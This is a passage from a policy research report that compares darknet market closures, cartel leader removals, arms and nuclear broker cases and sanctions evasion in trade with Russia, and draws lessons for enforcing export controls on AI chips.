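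The average covers every kind of closure, including those where a market's operators disappeared with their customers' money, so it is better evidence of how quickly users move than of the effect of police action. The gap between the mean and the median also implies that recovery took much longer after a few closures than after most.

Many users moved to other markets after AlphaBay closed, and activity jumped abnormally at Hansa and Dream Market. *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019) found a similar pattern in online discussions. Forum posts about AlphaBay and Hansa peaked on the days those markets closed, and posts about Dream Market peaked a week after Hansa's closure. Forum posts are a rough guide to migration because people who have lost money also post a lot, and the posts don't measure how many sellers moved or how much they sold.

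The recovery was fast because sellers kept their drugs, their suppliers and often their customers when a market closed, and needed only an account on another site. The brokers who advertise servers in Shenzhen are in much the same position. If the authorities closed the place where they advertise, the brokers could use another, as long as they still had servers to sell.

Operation Bayonet also shows how police can use displacement. The Dutch police left Hansa open after AlphaBay closed, so they could watch AlphaBay's users arrive and collect information about them. An export-control agency could similarly close one front company and watch for its replacement, although some chips might get through in the meantime.

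### Removing cartel leaders

Governments also try to weaken drug-trafficking organisations by arresting or killing their leaders, which researchers call the kingpin strategy. Mexico adopted it on a large scale from 2006. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) found that drug-related killings and homicides among the wider population rose after the removal of leaders and their lieutenants.

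In *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (2015; journal version 2018), Lindo and Padilla-Romo similarly found that captures of kingpins caused a large and sustained rise in homicides. They combined monthly homicide figures with a map of where each organisation operated, and estimated the effect from differences in the timing of captures.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo also tested other explanations for the rise. Homicides were at their expected level before the captures, so an earlier arrival of troops is unlikely to have caused it. The extra victims were mostly men of working age, the group most likely to work in the drug trade. Domestic violence and infant mortality, which might have risen if conditions in the area had worsened generally, did not change.

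This is good evidence about violence but weak evidence about the quantity of drugs, because homicides can rise whether traffickers move a larger, smaller or unchanged amount. Killings can rise because rivals are fighting over a leaderless organisation's territory while its shipments continue, or because drugs are scarcer and more valuable, as Castillo and colleagues found when Colombia seized more cocaine.

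There is less evidence on the trade itself. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* summarises political science research that found no link between removing cartel leaders and smaller drug flows. This doesn't show that flows stayed the same, because nobody measures them accurately. RUSI's *The Kingpin Strategy* argues that someone is always willing to replace a leader because the position is so profitable. After Colombia captured Otoniel, the leader of a large trafficking group, the group still imposed curfews and blockades across 180 municipalities.

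Removing leaders can also split an organisation. Crisis Group's *Crime in Pieces* counts at least 543 armed groups in Mexico between mid-2009 and late 2020, and links their growing number to the removal of leaders. Each smaller group may move less than the original organisation did, but together they could still move more. A rise in the number of chip smugglers after a big prosecution would be just as hard to interpret, for the same reason.

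### Licensed suppliers and replaceable brokers

The measures in the table differ too much to rank the effects precisely across cases, but the recovery times differ by far more than the flaws in the data could explain.

| What the authorities acted against | Remaining alternatives | Largest measured effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two US suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Other distributors and chemicals | Purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent | 4 months for price, about 18 for the rest |
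| Mexican pseudoephedrine importer, 2007 | Few, because Mexico was also cutting legal imports | Treatment admissions in Mexico fell 56 per cent | US use had only partly recovered by 2014 |
| Heroin networks supplying Australia, 1999–2000 | Small couriers | Opioid deaths fell 65 per cent | Deaths still low three years later |
| Suspect gun dealers in Chicago | Other dealers and older guns | New crime guns fell 46 per cent | No recovery time measured |
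| Online drug markets | Rival sites | A short fall in total trade | 9 days on average |
| Mexican cartel leaders | Deputies and rival groups | Homicides rose | Volume of drugs not measured |

The results differed because some customers could find someone else with the same access to goods and others couldn't. The size of the target doesn't explain the differences: AlphaBay was the largest online market of its time, and its users were trading elsewhere within days.

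When a criminal broker is shut down, its competitors want its customers and are already breaking the law. A licensed dealer's competitors have more reason to turn such customers away, because illegal sales may be a small part of their income and could lose them the whole business. This probably explains why the Chicago stings reduced total illegal sales, while the closure of an online market mostly sent its customers to rival markets.

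Licensed suppliers also depend on permissions and relationships that take time to acquire. A gun dealer needs a federal licence and a doctor needs the right to prescribe. Clifton had a factory and importers willing to supply it by the tonne. A new cartel leader needs the support of the organisation, but often has it already.

Governments can also change a licensed supplier's behaviour without closing it. The Milwaukee shop stayed open but changed what it sold, and the total number of new crime guns in the city fell. Regulators can influence such a business's sales before resorting to arrests, by inspecting it, suing it or threatening its licence. They have no comparable influence over someone whose whole income is illegal.

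Yet having few suppliers is not enough by itself to make a reduction last. Dobkin and Nicosia, whose study Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, attribute the success of 1995 to a highly concentrated supply of ingredients. But the ingredients were legal goods that many companies made or traded, so traffickers could find other sources. Pollack similarly argues in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* that suppliers had too many ways to find new manufacturing processes.

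Front companies in the chip trade most closely resemble Clifton, which also bought in bulk from legitimate suppliers and passed the goods to illegal customers. If the comparison holds, closing a front company would interrupt supply for months rather than days, unless another already had servers on order. A front company should take longer to replace than Clifton, because ephedrine came from producers in several countries, whereas chip smugglers depend on Nvidia and a few server makers.

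Server makers are more like the gun dealers of Chicago. Their legal sales are worth far more than any sales to smugglers, so a credible threat of penalties could make them refuse doubtful orders from every front company.

Because AI chips become outdated quickly, an 18-month interruption in supply would be a greater loss to their buyers than it was to methamphetamine users. Even if supply recovered completely, the chips arriving by then would be of a different generation.

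## Case histories of arms and nuclear brokers

Most of the evidence on arms and nuclear brokers comes from case histories, which investigators piece together from court papers, company registers and interviews. These brokers sell to a few governments and armed groups that keep their purchases secret, so researchers lack counts like the hospital admissions and traced pistols used to study drugs and guns.

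A case history can show who replaced a broker, which routes changed and how long the replacement took, but not how much would have reached the customers without action against the broker. Brokers who give up after one blacklisting rarely become famous, so the well-known ones look harder to stop than the average broker. Investigators know less about the people who quietly take over, though, which can make action against a broker look more effective than it was.

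### Viktor Bout's air fleet

Viktor Bout, born in Soviet Tajikistan in 1967, ran cargo airlines that flew weapons into several African wars in the 1990s. *Merchant of Death*, an investigation by the journalists' network ICIJ, reports that his planes often left the war zones carrying diamonds or coltan, a mineral used in electronics. His best-documented customer was UNITA, a rebel army in Angola under a UN arms embargo. The war had wrecked Angola's roads and railways, so UNITA depended on supplies by air. In December 2000, UN monitors described frequent landings in rebel territory by Bout's company Air Cess, in findings reproduced by Global Policy Forum.

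Several governments acted against Air Cess while Bout was free. When Belgian customs officers stepped up their checks at Ostend airport in mid-1997, the company left, and within three weeks Bout had formed another in Swaziland. Swaziland then struck his aircraft off its register, grounding 43 of them according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Viktor Bout*. Bout moved to the registers of Equatorial Guinea and the Central African Republic. The monitors said this would have taken only hours because the planes did not have to be in either country. Companies registered in different countries shared the same telephone and fax numbers. Bout lost his registrations but kept his aircraft and crews, and his main base remained at Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates throughout.

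Stronger measures also took years to work. Interpol issued a warrant for Bout in 2002, according to POGO's *Merchant of Death Arrested in Thailand* (2008), and the United Nations' *Security Council Committee on Liberia Updates Assets Freeze List* includes him. Thai police and US agents arrested him in Bangkok in March 2008, in a sting over a supposed arms sale to FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group. Thailand extradited him in 2010, and a US court sentenced him to 25 years in prison, according to the Daily Monitor's *Viktor Bout the fuel behind African wars*.

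The wars that made Bout notorious, in Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia, had all ended by 2003, so it is not possible to measure how his arrest in 2008 affected the supply of arms to them. UN panel reports from before the arrest do show how easily his customers could have done without him.

United Nations investigators (2000) traced one delivery to the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army in Sierra Leone that received most of its outside supplies through Liberia. In March 1999 a Gibraltar company bought 68 tons of weapons from Ukraine's state arms exporter. The head of Burkina Faso's presidential guard had signed a certificate promising that the weapons would stay in that country. Within days of arriving there, most were being flown to Liberia in a passenger jet belonging to Leonid Minin, a businessman close to Liberia's president. The jet had a VIP cabin with little room for cargo, but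 it delivered the weapons in repeated trips over about two weeks.

The rebels had other sources of weapons too. They disarmed a Guinean unit of UN peacekeepers in January 2000 and Kenyan and Zambian units that May, and some government soldiers reportedly sold them arms. Removing Bout would have left these sources in place.

Supplies to UNITA in Angola were greatly reduced by late 2000, well before Bout's arrest, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *UNITA rebels assisted by network of arms traffickers, diamond smugglers*. Government offensives from September 1999 had cost the rebels large airstrips and many of the diamond mines that paid for their weapons. UN monitors had put UNITA's diamond output at $800 million in 1996. UN pressure on UNITA's representatives abroad may also have contributed. But Bout was still trading, so supplies most likely fell because UNITA had less money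 and fewer places for planes to land.

### The end of the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan sold a much rarer product, centrifuge technology. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate out the form needed for reactor fuel or, after further processing, for bombs. In the 1970s Khan acquired centrifuge designs in Europe and built a buying network for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how he and his associates later used this network to sell the technology abroad. Iran bought designs and sample machines from about 1987, and North Korea also received centrifuge technology.

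Libya placed the largest order, for 10,000 advanced centrifuges with about 100 different components each. It also ordered a workshop to make more centrifuges and received drawings for a nuclear weapon. The network used workshops and dealers in several countries, including Malaysia, Turkey and Spain, to supply about a million parts. Many of the suppliers did not know what the parts were for. Most of the goods passed through a free trade zone in Dubai.

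In October 2003 US and Italian authorities had a German ship, the BBC China, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where they removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), the seizure gave Britain and the United States proof they could use without exposing their informants inside the network. Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December and told inspectors what it had bought. US officials then pressed Pakistan, which had long denied the allegations, and Pakistan detained Khan early in 2004. He confessed on television and was pardoned, then spent five years under house arrest, according to The Dispatch (2021).

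Nobody seems to have built a comparable network since, partly because few people had both the designs and the experience to combine the components into a working plant. Ordinary engineering firms could make many of the components themselves. By the end of 2003 Libya had received many parts for its advanced machines, but under the main order it had received no rotor tubes, the fast-spinning cylinders at the centre of each centrifuge. The network also had trouble with quality. One of two sample machines it sent to Libya lacked a coating that protects the metal from the uranium gas.

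Other measures accompanied Khan's removal. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to outlaw the supply of such technology to non-state groups and to control its exports. Governments also searched for Khan's suppliers in several countries at once. The lack of a successor may therefore be due as much to this wider campaign as to his arrest. Some associates had probably escaped and could return to the trade after a quiet period, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies dossier reported on by Agence France-Presse. Albright and Hinderstein also worried that copies of the designs could form the core of a new network.

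What the customers did next matters more than the absence of a successor. Libya stopped, but it had already been negotiating with Britain and the United States, so the seizure was not the only cause. Iran and North Korea continued. Iran has developed at least ten centrifuge models, and in 2010 a visiting American scientist saw what appeared to be about 2,000 centrifuges at a North Korean plant. Both countries relied heavily on their own illicit buying abroad and no longer needed someone to sell them a complete programme.

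Analysts dispute how much Khan's customers needed him. Albright and Hinderstein argue that Iran and Libya would have faced severe difficulties without him, and point out that the designs he supplied let Iran skip much of the hardest research. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examined centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state could build a basic machine without foreign help. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The two positions are partly compatible, since Khan could have saved a determined government years of work without being indispensable. Libya left much of what it bought in packing crates, which suggests that technical capacity also mattered.

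The action against Khan's network probably came too late to affect Iran much. His first known sale there was about 16 years before the seizure, and arresting him could not undo what Iranian engineers had learned. Buyers of smuggled chips are in a weaker position, because using a smuggled server doesn't teach them how to make the next generation of chips.

### Li Fangwei's changing companies

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, is a Chinese businessman who supplied Iran's ballistic missile programme with metals, graphite and guidance components. According to The Diplomat's *Wanted* (2014), based on research at King's College London, he was "not merely playing the role of middleman". One of his companies, Sinotech Dalian, had an 80,000-square-metre graphite factory in north-eastern China. Heat-resistant graphite is useful for rocket nozzles and the tips of missile warheads.

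The United States acted against Li's businesses for about two decades.

| Year | US action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | State Department blacklisted LIMMT, Li's first known company | LIMMT kept trading |
| 2006 | Treasury Department barred LIMMT from the US financial system | Li used front companies, many at LIMMT's address |
| 2009 | Treasury blacklisted Li, and New York prosecutors charged him | Li remained in China and kept trading |
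| 2014 | Federal charges, a $5 million reward, more blacklistings and seizure of $6.9 million | Sinotech Dalian stayed open |
| 2023 | Charges against Li's associate Xiangjiang Qiao over graphite sales to Iran | Qiao apparently remained at large |

King's College London's *Wanted* (2014) gives the date of the State Department's action. It also found that the eight "entities" the United States blacklisted in April 2014 were probably only four companies. A count of blacklisted names can therefore overstate what a government has achieved, even before anyone sets up replacement companies.

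According to the Justice Department, Li's front companies made more than 165 transactions in US dollars, worth about $8.5 million, between 2006 and 2014. *The great takedown*, from King's College London, separately puts his sales of prohibited goods to Iran's missile programme at more than $10 million. Neither figure is an estimate of the whole trade, because Li had reason to use other currencies and to hide who was buying.

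The 2014 seizure was unusual because it didn't need China's help. Chinese banks hold accounts at American banks so that their customers can pay in dollars. US law let prosecutors take the equivalent of Li's deposits in China from those accounts. The sum was about four-fifths of the value of the transactions they had documented. The loss seems to have hurt the network. *Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018), a study based on Chinese court and company records, describes a series of opportunistic lawsuits against Chinese suppliers in 2015 and 2016, possibly to recover money.

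Liu called the 2018 business the fourth version of the network. Its owners and company officers kept changing, but the main people, the Chinese company names and the factory stayed the same. Relatives held shares, and Li apparently registered some in the name of his dead mother. However, local officials ordered Sinotech to stop work in 2018 over environmental concerns, and Liu thought they might be becoming less tolerant.

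Li may have been in a Chinese prison since 2019. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) describes evidence from a German documentary, including a neighbour's account and the fact that Li's brother could not reach him. If he was in prison, that did not end the business. Prosecutors allege that Qiao used Sinotech to sell graphite to Iran from 2019 to 2022. The two payments they identified were only several thousand dollars each, but this doesn't prove that the trade had shrunk, because the sellers had good reason to keep money away from US banks after 2014.

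The state of the factory is just as uncertain. Filmmakers who visited in August 2021 found rusty machines, tall weeds and no workers. Krzyzaniak thinks the factory was still active, because company records listed at least eight employees and a satellite image from that October showed a truck outside. This is reasonable evidence that the business survived, but very weak evidence of how much it produced.

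China's government rejected the US charges in 2014, according to RFE/RL, leaving Washington to rely on blacklists, rewards and its control over dollars. Iran also had other Chinese suppliers. *A Chinese Firm Sidestepped U.S. Sanctions by Getting a New Owner* (Bacic, 2026) reports that the Treasury Department blacklisted Hitex in May 2026, accusing it of supplying carbon fibre, and that Hitex's owner soon transferred another of his firms to someone with the same surname. Traders who supply Russia have similarly used new company names.

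The network of Emily Liu, another Chinese supplier to Iran, could start again even more easily because it traded in electronic components and had no factory to move. The United States blacklisted Liu and three companies in 2017. According to the Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole*, two of the companies then closed, but relatives kept using the same Hong Kong agents, who register companies and give them an address. One relative set up a new supplier in 2024, which the United States blacklisted in October 2025.

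BIS has responded by requiring licences for shipments to the agents' addresses. The 16 addresses it listed in 2024 had housed more than 1,400 companies, so one listing can affect many front companies, as well as legitimate businesses. Some agents have resigned from blacklisted companies, but at least one moved to another building within a month of its address being listed. Even so, listing an address probably disrupts smugglers more than listing a company, because they lose the agent's services until they find a new one.

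### Share prices as evidence of embargo breaches

Case histories cover only the brokers that investigators found. In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2010) looked for embargo breaches using share prices instead of trade records. They assumed that some investors know or suspect when a company is selling arms illegally. If a war in an embargoed country gets worse, the share price of a company that obeys the embargo should fall, because its legal sales will take longer to resume. The share price of a company that breaks the embargo should rise, because demand for its weapons increases.

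They tested this with 153 listed arms makers and 18 sudden events in eight countries under UN arms embargoes. For each company, they calculated the part of the share price movement that the wider market did not explain:

abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

They estimated α and β for each company from the previous year's prices, then added up the abnormal returns for the three days around each event. They had no direct information on which companies were breaking embargoes, so they compared companies based in countries with high and low perceived corruption, on the theory that a breach is less risky where officials are easier to bribe.

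| Event during an embargo | Companies in low-corruption countries | Companies in high-corruption countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting got worse | −0.54% | +1.06% |
| Fighting eased | +0.32% | −0.49% |

The pattern held in 13 or 14 of the 18 events, depending on the group. It didn't appear when fighting changed in countries without an embargo, which makes it less likely that companies in corrupt countries simply make weapons better suited to such wars. Investors may still have been wrong about who was selling, or the makers may have sold to brokers who then broke the embargo.

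DellaVigna and La Ferrara also estimated the companies' illegal profits. In their main calculation, shares in high-corruption countries reacted 1.15 percentage points more favourably than those in low-corruption countries. The median company in the high-corruption group was worth $150 million, so the difference came to about $1.72 million. They assumed that worse fighting raises demand by 40 per cent, which adds 0.4 of a normal year's illegal profit. Worse fighting also makes the embargo more likely to continue, which they valued at another 0.59 of a year's profit. Dividing $1.72 million by the total of 0.99 gives a profit of about $1.7 million a year per company, in 1984 dollars. If demand rose by only 20 per cent, the estimate would be about $2.2 million.

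The losses at companies in low-corruption countries suggest that embargoes stopped some legal arms makers from selling, but they don't show how much of the lost supply other sellers replaced. The method is also much better at comparing groups than at identifying individual embargo-breakers. DellaVigna and La Ferrara found 23 cases in which a company's shares repeatedly moved in the direction expected of an embargo-breaker, but considered the risk of error too high to name the companies.

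UN reports on the embargoes named mostly brokers and none of the 153 companies. If the share-price evidence is right, investigators identified the people who moved the weapons but missed some of the manufacturers that profited.

Researchers could use a similar test on chip smuggling. If a listed distributor depended on illegal sales, its shares should fall when BIS closes a large front company and recover if the trade moves elsewhere. The test would not work well for Nvidia, because smuggling profits are too small a part of its value. It could also mislead for a server maker, whose shares might fall from fear of fines even if it had lost no sales. Small distributors would be better candidates, since among arms makers the shares of small companies reacted most strongly. Secret shipment holds would again make it hard to date the action.

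### Which broker a server reseller resembles

The three brokers differed most in what a replacement would need.

| | Bout | Khan | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill or asset | Aircraft, crews and contacts | Centrifuge designs and the experience to use them | A graphite factory and access to Chinese suppliers |
| State protection | Lenient aircraft registers and a base in the United Arab Emirates | Pakistan's government, until 2004 | China's government rejected US charges |
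| Substitutes | Several brokers and captured weapons | None known for a complete programme | Other Chinese exporters |
| After the main strike | No comparable wartime supply to measure | Libya stopped, but Iran and North Korea continued | The network apparently survived |

A reseller in Singapore or Malaysia most resembles Bout. Both move goods that someone else made, rely on false promises about the final user, and can register new companies in places with weak checks. The reseller also operates where the government may cooperate with Washington, as Thailand did over Bout and Singapore has done in its own fraud case.

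The arms broker Viktor Bout could buy from surplus stocks and state arms exporters in several countries, whereas almost every server in the known chip-smuggling cases contains Nvidia chips. Bout also needed aircraft and crews willing to land in a war zone, while a smuggled server can travel by ordinary freight. A server reseller should therefore be able to replace its transport more easily than Bout could, but have more trouble replacing its access to goods.

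Li is the better comparison for brokers inside China, whom US arrest warrants cannot reach and who can change company names. Sugon followed the same pattern when it created Nettrix after being placed on the Entity List. But unlike Li, who could make his own graphite, Chinese chip brokers cannot make Nvidia's processors, so action against their foreign suppliers can still affect them.

A server reseller has little in common with Khan, because Nvidia and its manufacturers hold the scarce knowledge in the chip trade. Arresting a reseller removes none of that knowledge. The reseller may have a supplier's trust, though, which a successor would have to earn again.

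## Customs records of trade with Russia under sanctions

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union restricted exports to Russia in more than 2,000 categories of goods. The United States, Japan and other allies imposed similar bans, but China, Turkey and India did not. Customs offices kept recording what crossed their borders. Researchers can use these records, unlike case histories of brokers, to estimate how much of the banned trade reached Russia by other routes.

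### How researchers measure evasion

Customs offices around the world label goods with the same six-digit product codes. The codes are so broad that a single one covers all processors and controllers, whether they are meant for a washing machine or a missile. The allies have put 50 codes on a Common High Priority List, which covers the goods that Russian arms makers need most, from computer chips to ball bearings and machine tools.

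Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers mostly rely on its partners' records. They also use mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. The importer's figure is normally a little higher because it includes freight and insurance. If Germany records far more exports to Armenia than Armenia records as imports from Germany, some of the goods have probably gone elsewhere.

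A rise in exports to Armenia could also have an innocent cause, so researchers compare sanctioned goods with goods that anyone may still sell to Russia. Suppose EU exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia triple while exports of other goods there double. A general boom in Armenia would explain the doubling, which leaves sanctioned goods 50 per cent above the expected level. Researchers then subtract any difference in growth between the two kinds of goods in exports to the rest of the world. Economists call this triple differencing. It probably understates evasion, because many Western companies left Russia voluntarily. Some of their unsanctioned goods must have travelled through Armenia too, and the method treats those as normal trade.

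### Goods rerouted through the Caucasus and Central Asia

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) applies these methods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can pass between them with few checks.

EU and British exports to Russia more than halved after the invasion. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by 25 to 45 per cent more than exports of other goods. This gap did not exist before the war. It appeared in April 2022 and widened until the end of the summer, so traders needed two to four months to build the new routes.

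The extra exports of sanctioned goods, including those from the United States, came to about $5 billion over March to December of 2022 and 2023. That was less than a tenth of the fall in direct EU and British exports to Russia. About half of the extra goods never arrived in the country named on the export papers. Trucks bound for Kyrgyzstan, for example, can cross Russia on the way, and the cargo could stay there. In 2021 Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded imports of certain engine parts worth about 95 per cent of what the EU and Britain recorded exporting to them. In 2022 the figure was 17 per cent.

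Displacement varied widely between products. For more than 450 product codes, the extra exports to the three neighbours replaced over half of the lost direct trade. They replaced 45 per cent for cars with large engines, about 60 per cent for printers and more than 100 per cent for laptops. Servers with AI chips resemble laptops more than heavy industrial machinery, since they are valuable for their weight and pass through many distributors. The average displacement of a tenth is therefore a poor guide to how easily smugglers could reroute these servers.

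China and Turkey replaced more of the lost trade than these neighbours did, mostly by selling Russia their own goods. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) similarly found that direct EU exports fell sharply while sales of comparable goods from China, India and Turkey grew. Chip smugglers have fewer substitutes to offer, so rerouting should matter more to them.

Chupilkin and colleagues also found two signs that pressure on the routes worked. In February 2023 the EU banned the transit through Russia of dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with military uses. After that, less of this trade went missing than the trend for other goods would have predicted, though some still did. Rerouting was also much weaker for products that buyers usually pay for with a letter of credit, a bank's guarantee of payment. Banks have to check the parties to these deals, and US authorities have fined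 some banks heavily for breaking sanctions.

### Military components

The KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks Russia's imports of the 50 priority goods. Its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) shows that the total value of these imports was down by more than half for an extended period, even though Russia's arms makers needed more of the goods. Direct sales from the allies almost disappeared, and China's share rose from between 25 and 30 per cent before the war to about 75 per cent.

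Russia had the most trouble replacing integrated circuits (computer chips), the most sensitive goods. In 2021 it bought about $20 million of chips a month from the Netherlands alone, and $63 million in December, apparently to build up stocks. Hong Kong became the largest supplier after the invasion but sold less than the Netherlands had. Many of the chips it sold were probably Western.

These figures come from the exporting countries, and exporters have good reason to hide sales to Russia. The United Arab Emirates publishes no trade figures by product, although an earlier KSE investigation traced about 5 per cent of Russia's priority goods in 2023 to it. Russian import records, which were leaked or sold unofficially, are very different. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) compares the two sources for integrated circuits.

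| Source | Monthly imports before the invasion | Monthly imports in 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting countries' records | $80–100 million | A third to a half of that |
| Russian customs records | $50–150 million | About $200 million for much of 2023, with peaks near $300 million |

By the first measure the controls caused a large net reduction, and by the second Russia was spending more than before. The Russian records are more convincing for this period, because the importer had little reason to hide a purchase from its own customs office. They also fit a 2024 report by researchers from the KSE Institute and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, which found that imports of battlefield goods had returned almost to pre-war levels. *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed* (Aris, 2024) covers that report. Benjamin Hilgenstock worked on both the report and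 the 2026 tracker, which has to use exporters' figures because the Russian records have been incomplete since 2023. The tracker includes the caveat that this undercounts evasion, so a fall of more than half is best read as an upper limit on the controls' effect.

Kossek and Stewart found that the value of Russia's chip imports rose while their weight fell slightly below the pre-war trend, so Russia was paying more for about the same quantity.

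### The price Russia pays

Sellers have charged Russia more as its dependence on them has grown. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the price of Chinese export-controlled goods rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Turkish suppliers raised their prices to Russia by 25 to 55 per cent relative to other markets.

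Russia's imports of ball bearings from China rose by 76 per cent in value but fell by 13 per cent in quantity, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. The price per bearing therefore roughly doubled. If nothing else had changed, the price elasticity of demand would be about −0.2, meaning that demand hardly responds to price. But the war also increased Russia's need for bearings, which makes demand look less elastic than it is.

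In a later edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) estimate that Russia paid about four times as much as China's other customers for Chinese priority goods in 2025, a premium of about 300 per cent. Machine tools were the only group of priority goods whose imports increased after the controls began, and Russia paid a premium of around 300 per cent for those too. However, for priority goods from all countries, Russia paid less than 50 per cent above the world price during most of the war. The premium on Chinese goods is higher partly because other countries buy many of them cheaply. The averages depend heavily on how researchers treat implausible prices, which are common in customs data. The overall premium appears to have shrunk in recent months.

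### The threat to foreign banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which let the US Treasury impose secondary sanctions, or penalties on outsiders, by cutting foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled business for Russia's military industry. Banks could be penalized even if they were involved unknowingly, according to ThePrint. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the order to cover business for many more blacklisted parties.

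The threat reached almost every intermediary at once, because brokers need a bank wherever they are. Banks in Turkey, China, the Emirates and Central Asia began to delay or refuse payments from Russia, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. A source told Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, that machinery exports had stopped simply because the products resembled military equipment.

The figures below cover different goods, so they are useful for following each hub over time and not for comparing hubs.

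| Hub | Goods | Before | After pressure on banks | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | All exports to Russia | About $1.05 billion a month in early 2023 | $0.7 billion a month in early 2024 | Still the main route for EU military goods in the ifo study |
| Hong Kong | Priority goods | $150 million a month in late 2023 | Down 28 per cent in January to May 2024 | Main source of integrated circuits in 2025 |
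| Mainland China | Priority goods | Not published on the same basis | Down 19 per cent in January to May 2024 | About three-quarters of Russia's supply in 2025 |
| India | Mainly electronic components | $1–10 million a month in 2023 | $69 million in June 2024, $137 million in August, $7 million in September | No later monthly figure |
| Malaysia | Mechanical and optical parts | Not given | $20 million in August 2024 | Under $1 million in most months of 2025 |
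| Thailand | Priority goods | Not given | A record $32 million in February 2025 | No later figure |

The Turkish figures come from the Financial Times' *Turkey's trade with Russia drops after US pressure* (2024). The percentage falls for Hong Kong and mainland China come from US Commerce Department data in *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The starting figure for Hong Kong comes from a separate set of customs records. The figures for India, Malaysia and Thailand come from Risinger and colleagues.

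Sales from India to Russia surged in early 2024, just as banks elsewhere were turning away Russian business. It looks as if some of the trade moved to India at first, although Russia and India also had their own reasons to balance their booming trade. In July the US Treasury reportedly wrote to India's banking association with a thinly veiled warning. Exports rose again in August and then fell by 95 per cent in a month. The warning took about two months to work, which is plausible if exporters first shipped goods already on order.

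*The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026), a study by the German research institute ifo, provides the best evidence on the total. It used Russian import declarations for 42 military-relevant products and found that the bans had raised the cost of this trade by only 19 per cent. Under the formula for a smuggler's break-even price, losing about one shipment in six would have the same effect.

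Stronger enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries then had a much larger effect. From September 2022 to January 2024, monthly flows of EU goods to Russia through other countries were 13 to 24 per cent of the pre-war level. In the last quarter of 2024 they were about 6 per cent, according to osna.fm's *EU Military Goods Still Reach Russia via Third Countries, Study Finds*. If the records are complete, half to three-quarters of the remaining evasion disappeared, and the fall lasted for most of a year.

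The ifo researchers describe their estimates as a lower bound, since they miss false declarations and private smuggling. The missing Russian records matter more here, because if coverage got worse during 2024, some of the recorded fall could be due to missing data. The EU also extended its bans to all 42 products and made suppliers liable for evasion they should have known about, so the fall can't be attributed to the bank threat alone. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid China after the order, which suggests that China's own goods kept arriving. EU-made goods could have become scarce at the same time, because the two studies cover different products.

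In the ifo study, Turkey accounted for 36 per cent of the indirect trade, China for 23, Hong Kong for 16 and the Emirates for 10 (De La Feld 2026, *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey*). Because these four hubs handled 85 per cent of the trade, putting pressure on hubs is more practical than it would be if the trade were spread over dozens of countries.

What happened after 2024 is less clear. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* reports that sales of some priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose in 2025. China's total exports to Russia fell in 2025 but grew by more than 20 per cent in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion, according to the Bank of Finland's institute, BOFIT (2026). This growth means that Chinese banks were again processing a great deal of Russian business, though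 it doesn't prove that military supplies recovered, because most of the goods are civilian. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2025) notes that Russia has moved payments to China's own system for transfers between banks and that the United States has become less inclined to act.

Russia's own government has also reduced imports. According to The Moscow Times (2026), imports of Western goods without the brand owners' consent fell by nearly half in 2025. Tighter Russian checks on goods arriving through Kazakhstan disrupted trade late that year, holding up as much as a tenth of all imports by November. Western sanctions therefore do not explain the whole fall.

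Like the gun dealers in Chicago, a bank has far more to lose from a penalty than it earns from illegal customers. Threatening banks with penalties would probably work best against chip smugglers when a front company pays a server maker through an international bank. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells to a Chinese buyer for yuan has much less to fear from such penalties.

### Hong Kong companies and their successors

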